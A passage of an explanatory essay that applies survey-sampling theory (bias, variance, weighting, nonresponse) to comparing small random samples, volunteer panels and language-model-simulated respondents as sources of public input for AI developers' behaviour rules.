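# Small random samples, volunteer samples and simulated respondents: survey-sampling theory and public input on how AI should behave

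## What is being estimated when a public is asked how an AI should behave

Collective alignment means gathering many people's preferences and using them to set the rules that developers train an AI model to follow. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have begun to do this with surveys, usually of about a thousand volunteers. Researchers can also use the models in place of the public, by giving a model a short description of a person and having it fill in a questionnaire as that person might. They can repeat this as many times as their budget allows.

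Suppose a developer with a fixed budget wants to know what share of some population would approve of a proposed rule for its model. It could ask 300 people chosen at random, 1,000 volunteers from an online panel, or 100,000 simulated respondents, meaning a language model prompted 100,000 times to answer as a described person would. One survey provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, and simulation costs far less. The price gap is smaller for volunteer samples. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, note that online panels remain relatively cheap, though some researchers may accept more error once a model's answer costs less than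 a panel member's.

### How answers become behaviour

Public answers can influence a model through a written rulebook. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a target for training and evaluation. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude’s Constitution* (2026). *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) explains that in constitutional AI, a training method, the model first learns from responses revised against excerpts of the document, and then from feedback that an AI derives from the document in place of human ratings. Developers can also use public answers without a rulebook, by having people rank example responses and then training or testing the model on the rankings, which leaves the underlying values unstated. The public survey reported in *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) combined the two approaches. Participants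 ranked four candidate responses to each prompt, a reasoning model ranked the same four by applying the Model Spec, and the rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed edits to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred some and rejected others. A survey figure is therefore one input to a decision that the company makes.

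### The quantity and the population

The running example here is the yes-or-no question "Should the assistant give its own view on a contested political issue?" Developers have to settle this. Anthropic wants Claude generally to avoid unsolicited political opinions, and learntechmaury's *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* connects this rule to the company's wish for people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that a user can override only with an explicit instruction. Political content was also one of the areas where the rankings given by OpenAI's participants differed most from the Model Spec.

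Both companies' rules depend on whether the user has asked for an opinion, which the example question does not specify. Someone who dislikes unprompted political commentary might welcome a direct answer when they ask for one. The quantity to estimate therefore has to include the question's exact wording. It is the share of the target population (everyone whose views the estimate is meant to describe) that would say yes to this question if a surveyor could ask all of them under the same conditions.

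The sampling frame is the list or procedure from which the surveyor selects people, and it may be smaller than the target population. OpenAI recruited people in 19 countries but required them to read English. If the target is everyone who uses its models, users who cannot read English fall outside the frame, and recruiting ten times as many participants in the same way would still exclude them.

OpenAI also had to infer what participants in that project thought of its rules from how they ranked particular responses to prompts its researchers had picked. The company concedes that moving from judgements on single conversations to a general rule "is not an exact science", and it did not ask the participants about the final proposals. The inference would have been just as shaky if they had been a perfect random sample of the world's adults.

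### Bias, chance variation and total error

Suppose that 40% of a country's adults would say yes to the running question. A survey is unlikely to return exactly 40%, because of bias and variance. *The total survey error framework*, a chapter of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, illustrates both with 1,000 imagined repeats of the same survey. Bias is the difference between the average of those repeats and the true value. Variance measures how widely the repeats scatter around their average, and its square root gives the typical size of the chance variation in a single survey.

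The two combine in a simple way. Write P for the true share, E for the estimate from one survey, and M for the average of E over all the repeats. The error E − P splits into (E − M) + (M − P). Squaring this gives (E − M)² + (M − P)² + 2(E − M)(M − P). Now average over the repeats. The last term vanishes, because E − M averages to zero, and what remains is:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

The root-mean-square error, the square root of the mean squared error, is the typical size of a survey's total error in percentage points. For a yes/no question with n independent answers, the variance is M(1 − M)/n. The bias does not depend on n, so collecting more answers reduces the variance but not the bias.

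As a hypothetical example, suppose the random sample is unbiased (a generous assumption), the volunteer sample overstates the share answering yes by 4 percentage points, and the simulated respondents overstate it by 6.

| Design | Average estimate | Bias (points) | Chance variation (points) | Root-mean-square error (points) | Same, with ten times the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random | 40% | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
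| 1,000 volunteers | 44% | 4 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 100,000 simulated | 46% | 6 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The smallest sample has the lowest total error, and it is the only one that gains much from a bigger budget. But this ranking depends entirely on the assumed biases. With a bias of 1 point, the 1,000 volunteers would have a total error of about 1.9 points, which is lower than the random sample's. The simulated respondents would also have a lower total error than the random sample if their bias were 2 points. *Bit by Bit* warns against instinctively preferring unbiased methods for this reason. A method with a small bias and a small variance can give an estimate closer to the truth than an unbiased method with a large variance.

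Simulation can also have biases this small. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that simulated estimates were within about 2 points of real polls on Donald Trump's approval rating and the general vote for Congress, but as much as 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Their publisher, Verasight, is a survey company with a commercial interest in human respondents. How an AI should handle politics looks more like a newer question than like presidential approval, but that is a guess that needs checking.

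A very large simulated sample can mislead because it looks precise. The 100,000 simulated answers in the table give a figure that is 6 points wrong, yet its usual 95% margin of error is only 0.3 points either way. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) addresses this problem by limiting how many simulated answers to count, because too many produce confidence intervals so narrow that they often miss the human value.

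Combining several models only partly corrects their errors. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 international survey questions as people from 12 countries and compared the results with real responses. About 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all six models. Averaging can cancel the errors that differ between models, but not the shared part, and the averaged estimates still differed from the human shares by a mean of about 20 percentage points. The prompts specified little beyond the country, so more detailed descriptions of the respondents might work better.

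### Where error enters

*TED-On* (2019) summarises survey researchers' standard list of error sources, drawn from the work of Robert Groves and colleagues. Errors of representation concern who ends up in the data: people missing from the sampling frame, the draw of the sample, nonresponse, and mistakes in statistical adjustment. Errors of measurement concern what the answers mean.

Missing people cause bias only if they would have answered differently from those the frame covers. An online panel leaves out people who are never online, and their views on opinionated chatbots probably differ at least somewhat from those of chatbot users. Simulated respondents have no frame. The nearest equivalent is the model's training text, which Rothschild and colleagues describe as massive but not necessarily representative.

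Random and volunteer samples differ in how people are selected. In a random sample, the researcher draws the people to invite, every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of being invited, and the draw itself introduces only chance variation. Volunteers select themselves, so if heavy users of AI join panels more readily and also like hearing an assistant's opinions, a volunteer sample of any size will overstate the yes share. Some volunteers may also be bots. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five automated accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could collect $30,000 a month from open panels, compared with about $22 a month from cheating on Pew's own randomly recruited panel.

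People selected at random can still decline to answer. In June 2026, 3,488 of the 4,069 members whom Pew sampled from its panel completed a survey, a response rate of 86%. The rate falls to 3% when Pew also counts everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out (Pew Research Center, *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, 2026). The published margin of error of 1.8 points covers only sampling error. How much the low response rate biases the results depends on whether the other 97% hold different views, which the rate alone doesn't show.

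Analysts can correct some of this by weighting, for example by counting each young respondent for more if young people respond less often. This fails when people's willingness to respond depends on what they would have answered, as it would if people who are fed up with political talk refused surveys that mention politics. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports tests of a correction that combines weighting with a language model's predictions. When the chance of responding depended on the missing answers, substantial bias remained, and the confidence intervals almost never contained the true value.

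Question wording and misreporting can bias results even in an ideal sample. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* (Meyer, Mittag and colleagues, 2026) compared a major US government survey with administrative records for eighteen measures of income and benefits. Bias exceeded 40% for nearly half of them. The largest source was respondents failing to report money they had received. Nonresponse, which gets most of the attention, mattered less. No administrative record holds people's true opinions, so researchers can check a survey about AI behaviour only against another survey, which has errors of its own.

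Simulated respondents are sensitive to wording too. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (2025) describes more than 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models, in which paraphrasing a question or changing its answer options shifted the results.

Simulated respondents also add an error that no human survey has, because a model must predict what each person would say. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents from the profiles of real participants in the European Social Survey and put the survey's questions to two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. On interest in politics, "quite interested" made up 33% of the real participants' answers, 80% of Gemini's and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. The profiles came from a high-quality random sample, so the gap came from the models'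 predictions, which were wrong in the same direction, rather than from poor representation. A simulated public this interested in politics may well be a poor guide to whether people want political opinions from a chatbot.

Specialists disagree about whether the standard list can be extended to cover such errors. Rothschild and colleagues hold that simulated answers are "not a sampling design" and lie basically outside a framework built around the human respondent. Sen and colleagues (2026), whose work Suchecki and Florès summarise, have adapted the framework to simulation by assigning error to each stage of the simulation's design. The disagreement makes little difference to the arithmetic, because an average guess that is 6 points from the truth has a bias of 6 points whatever the cause.

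### Whose views count

The 40% assumed so far is the share of one country's adults who say yes. Suppose that two-fifths of those adults use the assistant, and that 55% of users and 30% of non-users say yes. Even a perfect census of the country would then give 40%, which is 15 points below the figure for users. That gap is larger than any bias assumed in the table. Nobody can judge whether the developer's sample is representative until the developer says which population it means.

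There are serious arguments for different choices of population. Beltoft and colleagues, using Denmark as their main example, argue that a nationally developed model should answer to the society it serves, because commercial models made for use everywhere are not fully accountable anywhere. Yet they also adopt Jürgen Habermas's principle that a norm is legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to it, and the people affected by a model need not be citizens or even users. For example, a voter who never uses a chatbot still lives with the results if chatbots sway other voters. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) counts every affected party as a stakeholder, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls for input from the populations that AI systems affect.

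The wider the population, the harder it is to find a sampling frame for it. A country may have a register of addresses, and a company has a list of its account holders, but no list exists of everyone whom a language model affects. Weighting is also contentious. An international survey could count every person equally, which gives India far more say than Denmark, or count every country equally, which gives each Dane far more say than each Indian. Bachmann and colleagues think a democratic body should decide these weights, for instance a deliberative council with expert advisers. But someone must then choose the council, and Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge the same circularity in founding any constitution. Sampling theory cannot resolve this, because someone has to choose the population before a survey can describe it.

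Once a developer has made that choice, it can spend its budget in one of four ways. Advocates of a small random sample argue that its error is mostly due to chance and can be estimated with a formula, while the bias of a larger non-random sample is unknown. Those who favour real volunteers reply that weighting the sample to match the population on known traits removes enough of the bias, at a price developers will pay. Advocates of simulated respondents argue that models now predict human answers well enough, and cheaply enough, to cover many more questions and groups than any survey could. The fourth option is to have a model predict everyone's answers and use a small sample of real people to measure and correct its mistakes.

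## The case for a small random sample

In a small random sample, the researcher sets each person's chance of selection and can use those probabilities to calculate the likely chance error, without a model of how people answer. Statisticians call this design-based inference.

### Neyman's argument

In the 1920s Italy planned to destroy the original forms from its 1921 census, and two statisticians, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani, had to choose a sample to keep. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts to match the national averages on seven characteristics, including the birth rate. The match was satisfactory on those seven but often poor on other characteristics.

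In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), Neyman explained that Gini and Galvani's sample went wrong because they in effect assumed a linear relationship between whatever they wanted to estimate and the characteristics they had matched. He plotted average income against the birth rate for the Italian districts, and the relationship was far from linear. He could check this only because he had figures for the whole country, which a researcher with only a sample lacks. Neyman conceded that hand-picked samples sometimes give perfect results, but he attributed those results to the investigator's intuition and good luck.

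Neyman proposed a stricter standard. He called a sampling method "representative" if the researcher can attach an interval to every sample it might produce, and those intervals miss the true value no more often than a rate fixed in advance, "whatever the unknown properties of the population". These are called confidence intervals, a term Neyman introduced in this paper. About one in twenty 95% intervals will still miss the true value. For general use, he recommended stratified random sampling, in which the researcher divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each.

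A developer that recruits volunteers to match the census on age, sex and education is doing roughly what Gini and Galvani did. How well its sample represents the country's views on chatbots giving political opinions depends on how closely those views follow the three traits, which the developer doesn't know. W. Edwards Deming, in *Boundaries of Statistical Inference*, compared trusting such a sample to judging a container of apples by its top layer. The top layer is a good guide if the apples are well mixed, but the grocer may have put the best ones on top. Selecting apples with random numbers has the same effect as mixing them, so the buyer doesn't need to trust the grocer.

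### Weighting by the chance of selection

In a random sample, some people can have a higher chance of selection than others. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) gave an estimator that works for such samples in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. Montaquila and Kalton derive it in a few lines in *Sampling from Finite Populations*.

Number everyone in the sampling frame from 1 to N. Let Yᵢ be 1 if person i would say yes and 0 otherwise, and let πᵢ be the probability that the sample includes person i. The Y's are fixed facts about people, and only the draw is random. Let Iᵢ be 1 if the draw selects person i and 0 if it doesn't. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the number of people who would say yes is:

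T = Σ IᵢYᵢ/πᵢ

Someone who had a one-in-5,000 chance of selection therefore counts as 5,000 people. Over all the samples that the procedure could produce, the average of Iᵢ is πᵢ, so the probabilities cancel:

average of T = Σ πᵢYᵢ/πᵢ = Σ Yᵢ

That is the true number of people who would say yes, and dividing by N gives the share. The derivation assumes nothing about people's opinions or the question, so it holds for a question about chatbots as well as for one about wheat. But it requires every person's chance of selection, πᵢ, to be known and above zero. Anyone with no chance of selection is missing from the sum, and weighting other people's answers can't restore theirs.

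The researcher can also estimate the chance variation from the sample itself. Write πᵢⱼ for the probability that the sample includes both i and j. Then:

variance of T = Σ (1 − πᵢ)Yᵢ²/πᵢ + Σ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ)YᵢYⱼ/(πᵢπⱼ)

The second sum runs over all pairs of different people. The sampling design fixes every probability in the formula, so we can also estimate the margin of error without outside assumptions, as long as every pair has some chance of being selected together.

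Being unbiased is a property of the procedure, and a single estimate can still be far off. The Penn State course lesson *Unequal Probability Sampling* uses three farms that produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, and estimates their total of 42 from two random draws, which are too few to rely on in practice. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate ranges from about 17 to 55, depending on which farms are drawn. It is never 42, although its average over all possible draws is exactly 42.

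Suppose a country has 9 million people in a majority group and 1 million in a minority. A proportionate sample of 1,000 would include only 100 minority members, so a developer that wants to report their views separately draws 200 of them and 800 of the majority. It asks all 1,000 whether they approve of a proposed rule.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
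| People drawn | 800 | 200 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 11,250 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Share approving | 60% | 30% |
| Number approving in the sample | 480 | 60 |
| Estimated number approving in the population | 5,400,000 | 300,000 |

The raw share is 540 out of 1,000, or 54%. This is too low, because the less approving minority makes up a fifth of the sample but only a tenth of the country. The weighted estimate is 5.7 million out of 10 million, or 57%.

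Unequal weights usually cost some precision, because the estimate leans harder on some answers than on others. The usual measure of this cost is a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, which *Effective Sample Size and Weighting Efficiency* implements as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example the weights add up to 10 million and their squares to 106.25 billion, so:

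effective sample size = (10,000,000)² / 106,250,000,000 ≈ 941

The 1,000 interviews measure national opinion about as precisely as 941 from a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of being selected. The developer doubled the number of minority respondents, which made the national estimates less precise by the equivalent of 59 interviews.

Kish's formula is an approximation because it uses only the weights, not the answers. In this example the two groups differ in their views, so drawing a fixed number from each removes some of the chance variation, and a direct calculation gives an effective size of about 967. The difference can be far larger. Zipf and Valliant (2025), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, estimate the total spending of mental health organisations from a sample of 50, in which organisations with more beds had a higher chance of selection. Kish's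 formula gives an effective size of about 8, while a formula that allows for the link between beds and spending gives about 70.

### Why the size of the population hardly matters

It seems odd that 1,000 people could describe a billion users about as well as they describe a town. But the chance error comes from the draw. If 40% of a population would say yes, each random draw has a 40% chance of finding a yes, however many people stand behind it. For a simple random sample of n people from a population of N, the variance of the estimated share P is:

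P(1 − P)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1)

The population's size appears only in the second factor, which is close to 1 unless the sample includes a sizable share of the population. The table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for an evenly divided public, where the margins are largest.

| People drawn | Town of 10,000 | Country of 10 million | A billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
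| 300 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. But 300 people are enough for some decisions. If 70% of a random sample of 300 reject a rule, the developer can be confident that most of the population rejects it. If only 52% reject it, even a sample of 1,000 would be too small to show whether most of the population does. The saving from using a small sample also disappears when a developer wants a separate figure for each of 19 countries, because each country needs a full-sized sample of its own.

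### When most people don't answer

All of this assumes that the people selected reply, but most don't. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on a February survey of 5,119 US adults from Pew's randomly recruited panel. The response rate from recruitment onwards was 3%, as in Pew's June survey. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for an August 2026 survey breaks down the same figure. The recruitment surveys had a 12% response rate, 74% of the respondents Pew invited to join the panel agreed, 40% of those were still active, and 92% of the active members in the sample completed the survey. These rates multiply to just over 3%.

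This is a serious problem for the theory, because a person's chance of appearing in the data is the chance of selection multiplied by the chance of responding, and Pew knows only the first. If 3% of the people selected respond, and 40% of those respondents say yes, the data alone show only that between 1.2% and 98.2% of everyone selected would say yes. Any narrower range depends on an assumption about the people who didn't respond. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, conclude that random selection is no longer an informative sign of a survey's quality. They work for Verasight, which sells both random and volunteer samples.

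The simplest way to weight for nonresponse uses adjustment cells. Say a developer invites 1,000 randomly drawn adults, half of them under 45, and asks the running question about political opinions. Of the younger half, 100 reply and 55 say yes. Of the older half, 300 reply and 90 say yes. The raw yes share among the 400 is 36%. The developer treats each age group as a cell and weights each respondent by the number invited in that cell divided by the number who replied. Younger respondents get a weight of 5 and older ones a weight of 1.67, which raises the yes share to 42.5%. By Kish's formula, the weighting reduces the effective sample size from 400 to 300.

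The correction is right only if, within each cell, the people who replied hold the same views on average as the people who didn't. Suppose the older group meets this condition, but only 45% of the younger people who ignored the invitation would have said yes. The true share among the 1,000 is then 38.5%. The weighted estimate is 4 points too high, while the raw one was only about 2 points too low, so weighting increased the error.

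The number of cells also grows quickly. Six age groups, five levels of education, two sexes, four regions and three party affiliations make 720 combinations, and a sample of 300 would leave most of them empty. Raking avoids this problem by using the population totals for each trait separately. The analyst scales the weights until the age groups match the population, then scales them again until education matches. This slightly upsets the age match, so the analyst repeats the cycle until every trait matches at once.

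Pew bases each panel member's initial weight on their probability of recruitment. It then adjusts the weights to match population figures, once for the whole panel and again for the people who complete a given survey, and trims the most extreme weights to limit the loss of precision. In August 2026 the adjustment covered age, gender, education, race, region, religion, party, internet use, volunteering, turnout and vote in the 2024 election. The published margin of error accounts for the weighting. For the February survey of 5,119 people it was 1.6 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 3,750, so weighting reduced the effective sample size by roughly a quarter.

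That list doesn't include AI use. If people who like chatbots are more likely to join the panel than others of the same age, education, party and internet habits, Pew's weights won't correct for this.

### Why low response need not mean large bias

The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) explains that the bias depends on two things, the nonresponse rate and the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. For an unweighted share:

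bias = nonresponse rate × (respondents' share − nonrespondents' share)

If 3% of people respond and the gap between respondents and nonrespondents is 2 points, the bias is 1.9 points, compared with 8 points if 60% respond and the gap is 20 points. When response is low, the gap matters far more than the response rate. Raising response from 3% to 30% would cut the bias by less than a third if the gap stayed the same. The bias might grow if the extra effort mostly brought in more people who were already inclined to answer.

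The evidence broadly supports this. Groves and Peytcheva compiled 959 estimates from 59 surveys where they could measure bias, and found very little correlation between a survey's response rate and the bias in its estimates. Brick and Tourangeau later reanalysed the data by giving each survey one overall bias score. As *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017) notes, their results depended somewhat on how they built the score, so the relationship between response rates and bias is less settled than the first analysis suggests.

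The National Research Council also describes a more direct test, which Pew ran in the telephone era. Pew compared a five-day survey with a 25% response rate against a longer, more persistent one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 points on the other seven. When telephone response had fallen to about 9%, Keeter, Hatley and colleagues still found the resulting bias "limited in scope" (*What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys*). These findings don't show that a 3% response rate is safe for every question.

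Two of the council's other cases show when weighting works and when it doesn't. In a 2005 survey of adult education, women responded more often than men, and weighting by sex solved the problem. In surveys of volunteering, the standard adjustments left the estimates too high, because people who volunteer are more willing to answer surveys than others of the same age, sex and education. These adjustments would probably also fail to correct for differences in people's willingness to give a company feedback on its chatbot.

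### How random panels compare with known facts

Researchers can test the whole procedure, including nonresponse, on questions where good government data exist. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* checks weighted results from three randomly recruited US panels, each with about 5,000 respondents in 2021, against 28 benchmarks on subjects such as health, work and voting. The panels' average error was 2.6 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for volunteer samples. The individual panels' averages ranged from 2.3 to 3.0, so the result doesn't depend on one well-run panel. The panels' average error was larger, at 3.6 points, for both adults under 30 and Hispanic adults.

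In Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, about half of the panels' 84 results were within 2 points of the benchmark, but 9 were more than 5 points off. All three panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, even though the weights already accounted for volunteering and voter registration. People who take part in civic life are evidently more likely to take part in surveys. Pew has since added turnout to its weights, which corrects that figure but may not correct estimates of other things that active citizens have in common.

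With 5,000 respondents, chance alone should produce an average error of less than 1 point. Most of the 2.6-point error must come from other sources, such as nonresponse, misreporting or faults in the benchmarks. A margin of 1.6 points accurately reflects sampling error but understates the uncertainty in the survey as a whole.

If the 300-person random sample in the earlier example had a bias of 2.5 points, roughly the size of the panels' average error, its root-mean-square error would rise from 2.8 points to 3.8. Increasing the sample to 3,000 would reduce that only to 2.7. So a real random sample also has some error that more respondents can't remove, and the case for it depends on that error being smaller than in other designs. The benchmarks are mostly facts about people's lives, though, and the panels might be more or less accurate on opinions about AI.

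There is still good reason to expect some advantage from random sampling. Pew recruits only people whose addresses it has drawn at random, so nobody can join its panel out of enthusiasm for AI. Pew can then follow up with the people it has drawn. In the February survey it offered $5 to $15, depending on how hard a group is to reach, and telephoned members who don't take surveys online, up to six times if necessary. Volunteer panels have no list of the people who never signed up, so they can't follow up with them. Random samples also need competent weighting. Courtney Kennedy, who heads Pew's methods work, says in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that some randomly sampled election polls were recently "way off" because the pollsters had weighted them badly.

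### Cost, and the missing list of AI users

Graham Kalton writes in a history of survey sampling that Neyman's paper shifted the balance strongly towards random samples, and that rising costs and growing imperfections have recently shifted it back. Pew pays its respondents an average of $11 per survey, which comes to about $56,000 for 5,119 people and $3,300 for 300. Recruiting them costs more, because Pew posts letters and payments to randomly chosen homes. A developer that recruited this way for a single survey, with the same 12% response rate as Pew's recruitment surveys, would have to contact about 2,500 households to get 300 responses. Buying space on an existing panel spreads the cost of recruitment over many surveys.

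Small groups are much more expensive to survey. Pew Research Center notes that reaching enough of their members is particularly costly for panels recruited by address. If a group makes up 2% of the population and the address list doesn't identify its members, a survey needs about 10,000 interviews to include 200 of them.

Pew also has an unusually good sampling frame in the US Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. No comparable file exists for the world's users of AI. Survey researchers can manage without a list of people by drawing places first. Neyman describes an agricultural survey in Bulgaria that divided about 5,000 villages into 28 strata and took 2% of the villages in each. A worldwide survey could draw districts within countries, then households, then one adult from each. But neighbours tend to resemble one another, so each extra interview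 in the same place adds less information. The design effect, the factor by which this inflates the variance, is roughly 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of interviews per place and ρ measures how alike the neighbours are. With 20 interviews per place and ρ at 0.05, 1,000 interviews are only as precise as about 510 from a simple random sample, and someone still has to pay interviewers to visit 50 places in many countries.

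A developer's own list of accounts is a cheaper frame. Montaquila and Kalton describe the ideal frame as one that lists every member of the population exactly once and nothing else, and account records fall short of this. A person with two accounts has two chances of selection, which the developer can correct by asking about other accounts and reducing that person's weight. A family that shares an account appears as one entry, so the developer has to choose one of its members at random. The developer also has to remove abandoned and automated accounts. These corrections still leave out people who use the model without logging in or through another company's product. The developer could add a second frame to cover some of them, but it would have to work out who appears in both. Even a perfect random sample of accounts would represent only account holders, and anyone who avoids the product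 because of how it behaves would have no chance of selection.

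## The case for real volunteers, weighted to match the population

The organisers of collective-alignment projects have no list of AI users to draw from, so they use volunteers. They typically recruit about a thousand people online and try to match the sample to the population on traits such as age and sex, either while recruiting or by weighting afterwards.

### The projects so far

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that runs public-input exercises on AI, surveyed 1,000 Americans for OpenAI. The organisation's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes how participants completed a sentence about what would make AI safe for the public and ranked one another's endings. Avoiding overreliance on systems that nobody fully understands came top, and worries about overbearing regulation came last. Six participants then discussed the results with OpenAI, which had promised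 to consider the findings and respond to them but had not promised to adopt them.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on the public's answers. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a survey company supplied 1,002 US adults matched to the population on age, gender, income and geography, but not race, which its tools didn't cover. Participants voted on rules for a chatbot and could propose their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions. The researchers then kept the statements with the broadest support across opinion groups, stopping at 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The model trained on the public version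 matched the model trained on Anthropic's version in language and maths tests, and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

The researchers also turned away anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But about two-fifths hadn't, and a developer can hardly assume that they want the same things from a chatbot as everyone else.

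OpenAI's 2025 study, described earlier, had about 1,000 participants. A third lived in the United States, and the rest in 18 other countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the ranking, in their native language if they preferred. The researchers had generated three of the four responses to reflect different opinions about the best answer. The 80% agreement between participants and the model applying OpenAI's rules therefore comes from deliberately contestable cases, and the figure might differ for everyday conversations.

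In January 2026 OpenAI released a dataset from the same study. Participants also rated criteria for a good response, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could write their own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). The cleaned dataset has 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, with an average of 16.7 people contributing to each prompt.

That is very few people for any one prompt. Even if they were a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error on an evenly divided question would be:

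1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16.7) ≈ 0.24, or 24 percentage points

If 10 out of 17 people want the assistant to give its own view, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 82%. An average over all 986 prompts is much more precise, although it still comes from the same thousand people.

The small numbers matter most when a developer looks for disagreements. OpenAI's researchers concentrated on the biggest gaps between the participants' views and the company's rules. If 17 random people answered a yes-or-no question about each of the 986 prompts, and the public was evenly split on every one, about 48 prompts would still show a majority of 13 to 4 or larger by chance. Searching for patterns across many conversations, as OpenAI did in one version of its analysis, gives some protection against this. Asking people directly about each proposed change, which OpenAI didn't do, would give more.

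Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the criteria carried over to new people and new responses. They brought back 685 of the original participants, recruited 297 others from 31 countries, and asked both groups to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. In both groups, when two responses had different scores under the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings of a prompt, the scores matched the combined order for about 75% of pairs. This is decent evidence that the criteria aren't peculiar to one set of volunteers, but weaker evidence about the public, because the second group had also chosen to take part.

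The most geographically ambitious project is the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, which recruits people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and brings them together in online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. Zarinah Agnew, the organisation's research director, writes that the dialogues run every two months, reach more than 70 countries and provide the "ground truth" for evaluating AI models. The organisation describes one round as a "stratified representative sample". That round had 1,000 people from about 70 countries, an average of about 14 per country.

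Survey researchers would object to the word "representative". Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes advice from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that pollsters should avoid such claims for volunteer panels, and that publishing a margin of sampling error for these panels is misleading. The 24-point margin calculated above applies to a random sample of that size. Volunteers' selection probabilities are unknown, so they can't be used to calculate a margin.

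### What volunteers offer

Supporters of these projects want to learn more from the public than what percentage holds each view, and volunteers are most useful for this. One CoVal prompt asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The criteria with positive average ratings included presenting arguments on both sides, but also taking a clear, one-sided stance. Another was to stay neutral unless the evidence was overwhelming. If a developer saw only yes and no answers to the running question about whether an assistant should give its own view on a contested political issue, it would not learn that the strength of the evidence mattered.

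Participants can also raise things the developer hasn't thought of. The public constitution in Huang and colleagues' experiment called for responses that people with disabilities can easily use, a specific focus that Anthropic's own document lacked. In OpenAI's study, a researcher who read participants' feedback on one conversation inferred that they would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated analysis of the same data did not identify this preference.

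A sample doesn't have to be representative to reveal new issues, because one person is enough to raise an issue. If 1% of people would mention some problem, and volunteers are as likely to do so as anyone else, the chance that at least one of n volunteers mentions it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 95% for 300 people and almost 100% for 1,000, but only 16% for the 17 people who see a typical CoVal prompt. A larger volunteer sample is therefore better for discovering issues than a small random one, at least if the developer asks everyone the same open question.

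Volunteers are also good enough for some quantitative work. The lecture notes *Sampling II* point out that associations between variables are usually more stable across types of sample than simple percentages are, and that experiments often generalise better still. A developer could show one wording of a rule to a random half of its volunteers and a different wording to the rest. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within the sample, even if volunteers support both wordings more than the public does. The difference would be equally large among the public if the wording affects volunteers and other people in the same way.

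Even critics of volunteer polls accept some of their headline figures. Pew Research Center uses only random samples, but Courtney Kennedy, its head of methods at the time, said volunteer polls may give similar results for adults as a whole on questions such as presidential approval. She thought they were much less reliable for young adults and for rare behaviours or beliefs.

### Weighting with a model

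Raking matches a sample to the population one trait at a time. Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) uses a statistical model to estimate the answer for every combination of traits, including those with no respondents.

The analyst first divides the population into cells, such as Kenyan women aged 30 to 44 with a degree. Write Nⱼ for the number of people in cell j, which comes from a census, and θⱼ for the share of them who would say yes. The share of the whole population who would say yes is:

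P = Σ Nⱼθⱼ / Σ Nⱼ

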